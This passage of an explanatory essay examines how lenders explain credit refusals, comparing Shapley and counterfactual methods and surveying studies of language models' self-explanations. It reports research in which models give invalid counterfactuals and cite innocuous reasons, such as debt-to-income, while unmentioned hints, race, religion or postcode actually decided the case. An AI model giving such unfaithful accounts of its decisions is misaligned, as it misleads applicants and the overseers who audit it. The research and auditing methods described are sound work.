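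Nair and colleagues' own example shows a similar gap between the main reason for a refusal and the nearest remedy. They simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten features each, trained a neural network to predict default, and refused anyone whose predicted risk was above 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference profile. The age of the applicant's oldest credit account made up about 59% of the difference, and the number of credit inquiries in the past year made up 31%.

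That applicant narrowly missed approval. Their log-odds of default, the scale the procedure uses, were 3.24 above the reference profile but only about 0.22 above the cutoff. Their three inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01, or roughly 0.34 each, so one fewer would probably have been enough for approval. A counterfactual would therefore have cited inquiries, although the young credit file accounted for nearly twice as much of the difference from the reference profile.

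The Shapley result is also limited: it divides a difference exactly, but that difference depends on the reference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes this dependence and adds that, when a lender groups related features, the calculation may attribute the adverse decision to revolving credit as a whole without showing whether the cause was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. The lender still has to work out which of these to put in the notice.

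### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

A lender can't settle the matter by measuring which explanation is more faithful to the model, because the result can depend on the measure. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight published measures of faithfulness and proved that three of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Two of those three are easy to describe. "Sufficiency" asks whether the model still supports its decision when it has only the factors in the explanation. "Comprehensiveness" asks whether that support falls when those factors are removed. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either utilisation above 50% or more than one late payment, and an applicant has both. The explanation "utilisation" does well on sufficiency, because high utilisation alone leads to a refusal. It does badly on comprehensiveness, because without it the model still refuses on account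 of the late payments. (The third measure, "infidelity", applies to numerical importance scores and checks how well they predict changes in the model's output.)

According to Shanklin and colleagues, each measure involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Requiring an explanation to be accurate about the model doesn't settle these choices, because a list of factors can mean different things, such as that the factors were enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on them. The right measure depends on what people will use the explanation for.

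Shanklin and colleagues studied importance scores and lists of factors, and only suggest that their analysis may extend to counterfactuals. If it does, a counterfactual has the advantage of making an unambiguous claim. "Had your utilisation been 45%, I would have approved" means that this one change would have reversed the decision, and one fresh run of the model with that change can confirm it. But a lender that gives this sentence as its reason for refusing is also claiming that utilisation was the main thing wrong with the application, which the re-run doesn't test.

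Combined factors are a problem for both approaches. In Shanklin and colleagues' example from the previous section, the Shapley letter lists delinquency and inquiries, which add 3 and 2.5 points of risk, but leaves out the short credit history and high utilisation, which add 4 points only in combination. Suppose the applicant needed to lose 3.5 points to be approved. Correcting either utilisation or credit history alone would be enough, but correcting either delinquency or inquiries alone would not. The counterfactual would therefore direct the applicant to a factor missing from the Shapley letter.

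The model that refuses credit for either high utilisation or late payments would still refuse an applicant with both problems who fixed only one. A lender would have to search for changes to both factors at once to find a counterfactual.

### How well explanation tools work for lenders

These disagreements would matter less if commercial tools reliably found the same reasons. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) describes a study of this question by FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, and two Stanford professors. Seven companies, including Zest AI and Fiddler, applied their tools to the same credit models, and the research team added several open-source tools.

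The four shared models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. Four of the companies also supplied their own models. All the models used credit bureau records from a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017. The bureau hid some feature descriptions, so the companies had less chance than a real lender to notice when a result made no sense.

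Blattner and Spiess judged the tools on three criteria. Fidelity is how reliably a tool identifies features that relate to the model's decision. Consistency is the extent to which different tools identify the same features. Usability is whether the information helps people do something, such as improve their chances of approval or comply with a regulation. Separating fidelity from usability is helpful here because a counterfactual could do well on usability while giving an incomplete account of the decision.

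Some tools identified relevant information about the models in each of the three areas of regulation studied: adverse action notices, discrimination and model risk management. No tool or approach was best in all three. Blattner and Spiess conclude that a lot depends on how lenders and vendors choose and use the tools. These results are moderately encouraging for lenders with conventional models, but the project didn't test language models that explain themselves.

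Banks have since reached a similar position. FinRegLab's April 2026 *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting*, which came out of discussions with a group of banks, advises lenders to validate that each explanation technique is reliable in the setting where they will use it, so a vendor's assurance that its method works in general wouldn't be enough.

### The lender's choice among true statements

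So far, the lender has had two or three counterfactuals to choose from, but in practice there can be far more. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied a common type of model to German Credit, a standard research dataset with 20 features per person. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.

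They also tested how far counterfactuals depend on the choice of model. They used gradient-boosted trees to generate a range of counterfactuals for a typical person, then tried them on a logistic regression that had reached the same decision about that person. Fewer than half still changed the decision. This was a simple experiment on a small dataset, so the exact figures may not hold for a modern lender. But real credit files usually have more features, which would tend to increase the number of counterfactuals.

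Bordt and colleagues worry about this because a refused applicant and a lender have opposing interests. The applicant may want to show that the decision was discriminatory, while the lender would prefer an explanation that nobody can challenge. With 100 true statements available, the lender can send the one about card balances and omit the one involving a postcode without lying. Even an honest lender may do this by accident if its software tends to select changes that sound like sensible financial advice.

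One reply is that lenders already have this kind of freedom, since the commentary's two methods can produce different letters for the same refusal. Bordt and colleagues' results partly support this reply. They also compared four tools that score the importance of features, and the tools gave markedly different answers about the same person. If ambiguity disqualified counterfactuals, it would also disqualify most of the alternatives.

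However, the commentary allows other methods for scoring systems only if they produce substantially similar results. A counterfactual search fails that condition for the applicant who scored 570, since it gives only utilisation, whereas the method based on applicants near the pass mark gives credit history and late payments first. Choosing a method once for everybody also differs in practice from choosing a statement separately for each applicant, because an examiner can review a fixed method, and a lender that adopts one doesn't know in advance whom it will embarrass. Barocas and colleagues want the law to make lenders disclose the method they use, which would help.

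Another reply is that the lender can send several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommended this because a single one may concern something the applicant can't change. Sending several does help, since an applicant who learns about both income and utilisation can choose between them. But even a full set of one-factor counterfactuals can miss the biggest reason. Suppose the applicant was 30 points short, and a perfect credit history would have added 28 points and a perfect payment record 20. Neither change alone would have been enough, so no true one-factor counterfactual mentions either, although they were the two largest shortfalls. The lender would have to include combinations of factors, and the number of possible statements would grow quickly. Barocas and colleagues add that outsiders could reconstruct the model from enough counterfactuals, so lenders are unlikely to provide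 many.

### What the lender can put in the notice

A true counterfactual can serve as the statement of reasons when the factors it changes include all of the principal reasons and every one of those factors counted against the applicant. For example, if a fixed rule rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, "had you not had a bankruptcy in the past two years, you would have been approved" gives the reason for the refusal. The same is true for an applicant whose only serious weakness is high credit utilisation. But the lender can't tell from the counterfactual alone whether it meets these conditions. It has to identify the principal reasons in some other way first, and it could then list them without using a counterfactual.

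The counterfactual is more useful as an addition to the list of reasons. Nothing in the commentary on reasons forbids a lender from telling applicants more than the minimum. For the applicant who scored 570, the notice could read: "Principal reasons: length of credit history; late payments; credit card utilisation. If your utilisation had been 45% and everything else had been the same, we would have approved this application." Only the list is needed to meet the duty, and the counterfactual could not replace it.

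## How often a model's counterfactual about itself is true

A lender that writes "if your utilisation had been 45%, we would have approved this application" in its notice needs that sentence to be true. If a language model made the decision, the easiest way to get the sentence is to ask the model. Since 2024, researchers have tested such answers by running the model afresh on the changed input. Many of the answers are wrong, and the error rate depends heavily on the model, the task and the wording of the question.

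### What the model does when someone asks

A language model writes text piece by piece, each based on the text before it. When someone asks what would have changed its decision, the model continues the conversation with a plausible altered case. Some models write out intermediate reasoning first, which lets them compare several altered cases, but they don't rerun the decision on any of them.

In one example from Mayne and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 70B (a model with 70 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts) had judged that a house was worth more than $1.5 million. The house had 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors. The researchers asked the model to revise the data so that its own answer would have been "below". It reasoned that larger homes tend to cost more and that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, then settled on 2,000 square feet, two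 bathrooms and two floors. The model reasoned only about houses in general, not about how it would answer.

An answer produced this way can still be right. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that a model may not need any knowledge of itself. If it imitates human judgement well enough both when it decides and when it explains, its explanations will match its decisions. Most lenders prefer lower card balances, so a model that says lower balances would have helped is probably right about itself too. But the model can't get the 45% figure from general knowledge about lending, because that figure depends on this particular model and the lender's prompt.

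### Early tests on text

Madsen and colleagues illustrate the re-run check with a hiring decision. Llama 2 70B rejects a CV for a senior software job. When asked for an edit of five words or fewer that would change its answer, it replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. In a new session, the model accepts the edited CV, so the counterfactual is valid.

Madsen and colleagues got less encouraging results when they systematically tested five models on four text tasks, including judging film reviews and answering multiple-choice questions. The Llama 2 and Mistral models consistently produced valid counterfactuals only for the film reviews, and the Falcon models didn't do well on any task. A failed check doesn't prove that a model can't explain itself, since another prompt might have worked. But as Madsen and colleagues note, ordinary users may not question the explanation they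 get, so it needs to be valid however they word the request.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between tasks. They asked three small models to judge 200 film reviews as positive or negative, and to sort 200 food recall notices into six types of hazard. The two larger models' counterfactuals were valid for 94% and 95% of the reviews, but for only 29% and 41% of the recall notices. The smallest model's were valid for 39% of the reviews and 11% of the recall notices.

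When the models failed on the recall notices, they had usually found the important word but hadn't replaced it with something that would change the answer. Llama 3, for example, changed "salmonella" to "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard. A lender could get the same error if a model correctly picked out card utilisation and then named a figure that was still too high. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues later tested models of up to 70 billion parameters in *Mind the Gap* (2025) and again found that counterfactuals didn't necessarily change the prediction, though generating several and checking each one solved the problem.

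Film reviews are an easy case because changing "dull" to "engaging" throughout a review will almost certainly make it count as positive. A loan application is harder because the model has to choose a number, and nothing in the application shows where the decision boundary lies. The early experiments on film reviews also couldn't show whether a smaller change would have been enough, because nobody can try every possible version of a review.

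### An experiment that mapped every decision

Mayne and colleagues solved that problem by using cases simple enough to list in full. They built three datasets, each containing every possible combination of a few features:

- **Income:** does a person of a given age and level of education earn more than $50,000? With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 cases.
- **House prices:** is a house worth more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors? There are 1,600 cases.
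- **Heart disease:** does a patient have it, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol? There are 1,936 cases.

Each model answered every case, which gave the researchers its complete decision boundary. They could then look up whether a given counterfactual would have changed the model's answer, and find the smallest change that would have done so. They compared the counterfactuals only with the model's own answers, so its accuracy about real incomes or house prices didn't matter.

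They tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. After each answer, they asked the model to revise the case so that it would have answered the other way. In a separate continuation of the same conversation, they asked for the smallest such revision, one that would fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary". The second prompt also explained how to measure the size of a change.

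That measure was Gower's distance. For a case x with p features and an altered case x′, the formula is:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ)

For the house above, the area fell by 6,000 square feet out of a range of 9,500, the bathrooms by two out of a range of three, and the floors by one out of three. The distance is therefore (0.63 + 0 + 0.67 + 0.33) ÷ 4, or about 0.41.

Mayne and colleagues report three results for each model:

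- **Validity** is the percentage of its counterfactuals that change its answer.
- **Excess distance** is how much further a valid counterfactual goes than the closest one that would have worked. If cutting the area to 6,500 square feet had been enough for that house, at a distance of 0.04, the excess would be 0.37.
- **Exact match** is the percentage of cases in which the model found the smallest change that works.

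The table gives the average validity of the seven models, along with more detailed results for o3, the most capable of them.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asked for any counterfactual** | | | |
| Validity, average of seven models | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Validity, o3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean excess distance, o3 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| **Asked for the smallest change** | | | |
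| Validity, average of seven models | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Validity, o3 | 50% | 40% | 32% |
| Mean excess distance, o3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Exact match, o3 | 26% | 24% | 18% |

When the researchers asked for any counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it changed far more than necessary. To get a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with the maximum area and the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Llama 3.3 70B often turned a low earner into someone aged between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree, whoever the original person was. On average, the models found the smallest change in only 2.89% of cases.

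When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to change too little. Average validity on the income data fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The few valid counterfactuals were very close to the boundary, and most came from cases that had started near it. The average exact match rose to 14.9%. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest model in the experiment, had the best single score, at 31.5% on the income data.

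### Too much or too little

In the loan example, the applicant's card utilisation is 82% and the model approves at 45%. Suppose the lender asks the model what would have changed its decision, and the model overshoots by 0.42, as o3 did on house prices. With four features, changing utilisation across its full range adds only 0.25 to the distance, so the model must have changed at least one other feature too. It might answer, "had you earned $120,000, had ten years of credit history, no late payments and a utilisation of 10%, I would have approved".

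That sentence is true, but the applicant learns only that the lender would have accepted someone with a much stronger application. It also wouldn't work as a statement of reasons, because it changes every factor and so doesn't show which ones led to the refusal.

If the lender asks the model for the smallest change instead, it is likely to get something like the 60% sentence, which describes a change too small to get the applicant approved. This failure is worse for the lender because the statement is false. It is also harder to notice, because a modest change to one factor looks like sensible advice, whereas a loan officer might question advice to more than double an applicant's income.

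If the model's invalid counterfactuals always fell just short of the decision boundary, a lender could correct for this by adding a safety margin. Mayne and colleagues calculated excess distance only for valid counterfactuals, so their results don't show how far short the invalid ones usually fall. They acknowledge that these might be close to the boundary or a long way from it.

### Why the models miss

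If rewording a prompt changes a model's decision, the model has no fixed boundary to report, and a counterfactual might be true with one wording and false with another. To test whether this explained the invalid counterfactuals, Mayne and colleagues put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid in all 50 versions.

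The narrow band still matters to a lender because the smallest counterfactuals fall within it. A model that approves at 45% with one prompt might refuse at 45% with a slightly different one. A lender may want to quote a figure a little further from the boundary, even though the counterfactual would then no longer be minimal.

Poor arithmetic explains some of the failures, but not those of the reasoning models. The researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest by Gower's distance. The models without built-in reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The reasoning models were right 98% to 100% of the time, yet they were no better overall at producing valid, minimal counterfactuals.

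The more likely problem is that models don't predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning records from the house price task and found no explicit attempt to do so. The model often referred to the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system that the model couldn't inspect. They then gave it a six-step plan: propose a change, predict its own answer in a new session, check whether that answer reverses the original one, adjust the change, repeat for at least five candidates, and choose the smallest change that works. The model followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and many of its predictions of its own answers seemed wrong.

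Mayne and colleagues suggest that training causes this. Models learn to predict text about the world and to give good answers, but standard training never rewards them for predicting how they would respond in a separate conversation. If that is right, a better prompt won't be enough. Twenty rewordings of each request made little difference for Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers think new training objectives are probably necessary. But the tests of boundary stability and self-prediction each used only one model, so the explanation is less certain than the main result.

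### Larger models do better on text

More recent work gives some reason for optimism. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. One task was to judge film reviews, and the other was to decide whether a statement follows from a short passage. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse the classification, and then classified the edited version. With the basic prompt, validity rose steeply with size:

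| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 3% | 82% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 17% | 94% |
| Does the statement follow? | Llama 3 | 22% | 87% |
| Does the statement follow? | Qwen 2.5 | 53% | 94% |

Across all tests, each doubling in model size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human readers had marked as important.

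Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals. The two results are compatible, because much of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues measured came from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas the smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion. The tasks also differ in difficulty. In one sample exchange from Kalyvas and colleagues, a review calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging, and the model replaces all three criticisms with praise. That reverses the classification, but changing one or two of them might have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, so a counterfactual could score well even if it changed more than necessary.

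They also tried two other ways of asking. In one, the model wrote the counterfactual in the same conversation as its decision. This produced the highest validity in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. This gives lenders a modest reason to ask for the explanation straight away, although the approach lowered validity from 94% to 85% for the largest Qwen model on film reviews.

In the other, the model first listed the words that had caused its decision and then edited only those. The resulting counterfactuals stayed closer to the original text in 15 of the 20 combinations, and better matched human judgements about the important words in 15. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations less faithful, but their detailed results are more mixed. Validity was higher than with the basic prompt in 11 combinations and lower in nine. The clearest losses were in the three largest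 Qwen models, where validity fell on both tasks. For Qwen 32B on film reviews, validity fell from 92% to 82%, while the proportion of edits that matched human judgements rose from 43% to 60%.

A lender could easily make this mistake when designing its own prompt. Compliance staff can see whether a letter mentions sensible factors, and they would probably prefer the prompt that produces such letters more often. Unless they also re-run the applications with the changes the letters describe, they won't notice if fewer of the statements are true.

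### Financial data and newer models

The evidence from financial data is thinner and mostly concerns simpler claims. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared models' own accounts of whether a higher value of each feature had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on their classifications with SHAP values. On average, the models were right only a little more than half the time, and they made many mistakes even about the three most important features. If a model gets the direction wrong, an applicant who follows its explanation could make approval less likely. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) rightly treats a model's explanation of its own credit prediction as an unverified claim and compares it with SHAP values.

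A reason for rejection can also imply a counterfactual. If a model rejects a job candidate because their CV doesn't mention a qualification, the candidate will assume that mentioning it would have helped. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this kind of claim using short encyclopedia profiles of films and people as the "candidates". Small models chose one profile and explained what a rejected one lacked. Rastogi then added the missing fact and asked again. For one group of three models, adding the fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group of three showed no clear effect. About 32% of the models' specific complaints were about facts that the profile already contained.

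Self-explanations still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which one model answers a question and explains its answer, and a second model predicts how the first would answer a related question. The explanations improved these predictions for every model evaluated. They also seemed to contain information that an outside observer couldn't have supplied. But even if explanations improve predictions on average, the one given to a particular applicant can still be wrong.

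The newest models are good at explaining decisions when they can see the rules. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the written rules for systems such as public housing and student aid, along with requests denied under those rules. Many applicants had failed several rules at once, so correcting one problem would not have reversed the denial. In 92% to 99% of these cases, the five most advanced models cited facts that, if changed, could have reversed the decision. The test was fairly lenient, because an explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the denial, even if it didn't specify the right change. Performance was weaker when an applicant had four or more independent reasons for denial.

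These results suggest that current models can work out what would reverse a decision if someone gives them the decision rule. A lender whose language model judges applications on its own has no such rule to put in the prompt, because the model's decision boundary is implicit in its parameters. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, earlier models reported their own boundaries poorly.

### From small datasets to loan files

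Newer models have superseded all seven that Mayne and colleagues tested, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models. These may well do better, since larger models did much better than smaller ones on text. But o3, the strongest model tested, still failed at least half the time when asked for the smallest change, so general progress may not be enough.

The datasets were also much simpler than a real loan file. Mayne and colleagues expect models to have more trouble finding the smallest change when there are more features, and a loan file might contain dozens, along with months of bank statements. But a lender could ask an easier question, such as how high this applicant's utilisation could have been for the model to still approve them, with everything else the same. The model would then need to find only one number, but these experiments didn't test that.

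A lender can't assume its own model would match even the best of these results. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity of any model asked for the smallest change, 67%, on the income data, which had only two features. At that rate, a lender that sent 1,000 such statements without checking them would give about 330 applicants a false one.

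## Whether the model leaves out what really decided the case

A fresh re-run can show that a counterfactual is false, but it can't show that a true one leaves out something important. Suppose again that the applicant with 82% card utilisation lives in a neighbourhood that the model treats more strictly. Re-running the application with one change at a time gives these results:

| Card utilisation | Postcode | Decision |
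|---|---|---|
| 82% | the applicant's own | refused |
| 45% | the applicant's own | approved |
| 82% | another neighbourhood | approved |

If the lender asks the model what would have changed its decision, it may get only the sentence about card debt. That sentence is true, but a notice based on it alone may omit a principal reason.

Researchers look for such omissions by changing one detail in the input, then checking whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions that detail.

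### Hints that models followed without mentioning them

In early experiments described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested newer reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete.

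Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download), most of them newer than those in the earlier test. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both tests, scored 74.8% in Young's, nearly twice its earlier result.

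A more worrying result for a lender is that models mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. Using a rough keyword search, Young found a mention in about 87.5% of the reasoning records but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A lender that copies the final answer into a letter could therefore omit an influence that appears in the model's reasoning.

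A postcode is subtler than these hints, because nothing in the file tells the model to refuse people who live there. The closest evidence comes from Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails. When a model's answer followed the preference, its reasoning was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer if the model had to infer the preference, or if the information came from a software tool instead of the user's message. Both results held for all 15 models.

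This is only an analogy, because pleasing a user is different from judging an applicant. But a lending system may well fetch bank statements through a tool and leave the model to draw conclusions about the customer. Asking for fuller disclosure may not help much. Gema and colleagues told the models to say where each relevant piece of information came from and how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool and user messages for seven models and widened it for four.

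### Race and sex in simulated hiring

The clearest evidence from decisions about people comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had models screen real IT workers' résumés for interviews, changing the names to signal that the candidate was Black or white and male or female. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

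With a simple prompt, the models showed little bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gap reached 15 points with some individual versions of the anti-bias instruction. The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

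Karvonen and Marks searched the reasons given by three commercial models for keywords, had GPT-4o review them too, and found no mention of race or sex. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 résumés, but its reasoning didn't mention race or sex for any of them. A few of those decisions might have changed by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 to 11 points.

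Removing names doesn't solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks also took anonymous résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can signal things other than race, but the gap shrank considerably when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using unrelated data. That suggests the models were inferring race from the college.

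### The same test on loan applications

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on lending in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A program wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised a particular detail and one that removed or reversed it. A detail counted as an undisclosed influence if it changed approval rates by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

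All seven models had at least one undisclosed influence on their loan decisions, with effects ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five models favoured women. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application and approved another that had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The refusal treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Across all applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

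"Debt-to-income ratio" would look proper in an adverse action notice, because the ratio was in the file and a lower one might well have led to approval. Only the paired application shows that religion made the difference.

Leaving out an influence can make a notice inaccurate even if that influence doesn't involve a protected characteristic. Gemma 3 27B approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often. If tone was a main cause of a refusal, the lender would have to disclose it, even if it looked odd in the letter.

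The models mentioned some of the influences on their decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast was by far the most likely to mention demographic details, though it sometimes did so only to dismiss them as irrelevant to underwriting. Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal as a mention, so their list of undisclosed influences would omit race if a model dismissed it as irrelevant but relied on it anyway.

Other lending tests have produced mixed results. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that in the simpler of its two mortgage experiments, the recommended interest rate differed by race in 51% of cases, counting even the smallest differences. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found no reliable effect of race in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only in the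 applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple testing.

This result is encouraging about current models, but it doesn't show that a particular lender's system is free of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles in each field, and they signaled race only through names. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias until they made their prompts more realistic.

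In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found that their main model, Gemma 3 12B, treated 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications alike when only the racial association of the name differed. Yet the model's internal states still distinguished the two groups. By amplifying that difference partway through the model's calculation, the researchers could reverse nearly all of its decisions in some conditions. They also had another language model revise the prompt until the decisions became biased against applicants with Black-associated names, though the prompt contained no open instruction to do this. A lender that changes its prompt therefore can't rely on an earlier result that showed no bias.

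Tests specific to insurance are harder to find. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) covers ten kinds of high-stakes decisions and reports a demographic bias of 2.2%, compared with 5.8% for irrelevant signals of authority. An audit of race and sex alone would have missed the larger effect.

### Why explanations that help on average are not enough

Self-explanations contain useful information about how a model will behave. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much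 more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Language models that made the same predictions appeared to benefit far more. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. However, unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong answer. In one set of questions, most of GPT-3.5's gain came from guessing more often. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84% to 88%.

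*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* offers stronger evidence, from 18 newer models and 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as health, income and employment. Explanations raised the accuracy of predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation. In the income data, these failures were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. This suggests that the explanations failed mostly because the judgements were complicated to describe, and not because they specifically left out social bias.

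One of the failures did involve sex, though. GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded neutral, but the model followed it only when continuing would kill the men.

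A model's explanations can be accurate on average and still fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose a model refuses 100 applicants, 97 because of their card utilisation and three because of their postcode. If it always cites utilisation, its explanations will be 97% accurate but wrong for all three people who may have a discrimination claim. The lender owes each of them an accurate notice, and it can't defend a false one by showing that most of the others were true.

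### An innocuous reason for an unlawful refusal

Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give reasons. A loan officer who turns someone down because of their race has to write down either the real reason or a false one, and knows which it is. When a model makes the decision and explains it, there may be nobody at the lender who knows whether the stated reason is the real one. That reason matches the file and holds up when the model is re-run, so neither a compliance officer nor the applicant has much reason to suspect that the address mattered.

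Adding "neighbourhood" to the notice would make it more accurate, but it might not make the refusal lawful. If the model used the neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, the lender may have to decide the application again without it. Many of the effects in these experiments favoured women and minorities, but a white man refused because of his race or sex would also have a complaint, and a letter citing his card debt as the reason would be just as misleading.

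### Swapping names and postcodes

The lender can test directly whether the postcode mattered by running the same application with a different postcode, whereas asking the model produces another self-report.

Researchers used this method to study employers long before language models, sending them matching applications from fictitious candidates with different names and comparing the replies. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, proposed using these "correspondence experiments" to audit language models. They tried this on applications for teaching jobs in a large school district and found moderate differences by race and sex.

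For the refused loan applicant, the lender would keep the financial details the same, change the name or postcode, and run each version several times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so one run isn't enough. Each version also needs its own session. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names side by side, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias.

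The lender can also compare decision boundaries. With the applicant's own postcode, the model approves only once utilisation falls to 45%, but with the other postcode it approves at 82%. On cards with a combined limit of $10,000, living in the stricter neighbourhood counts against the applicant as much as at least $3,700 of extra debt. This comparison is more informative than checking whether a single decision changes. If an applicant is very close to the boundary, a slight influence can change the result without being a principal reason. If an applicant's finances are very weak, the model may refuse them with either postcode even though it gives the postcode a lot of weight.

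To find out whether the postcode matters in general, the lender has to test many applications. Suppose it runs 1,000 past applications with postcode A and again with postcode B. The model approves 40 of them only with A and 12 only with B, and the other 948 get the same decision both times. The approval rate is therefore 2.8 percentage points higher with A. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, shows whether chance could easily produce such an imbalance. It uses only the decisions that changed:

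(40 − 12)² / (40 + 12) = 15.1

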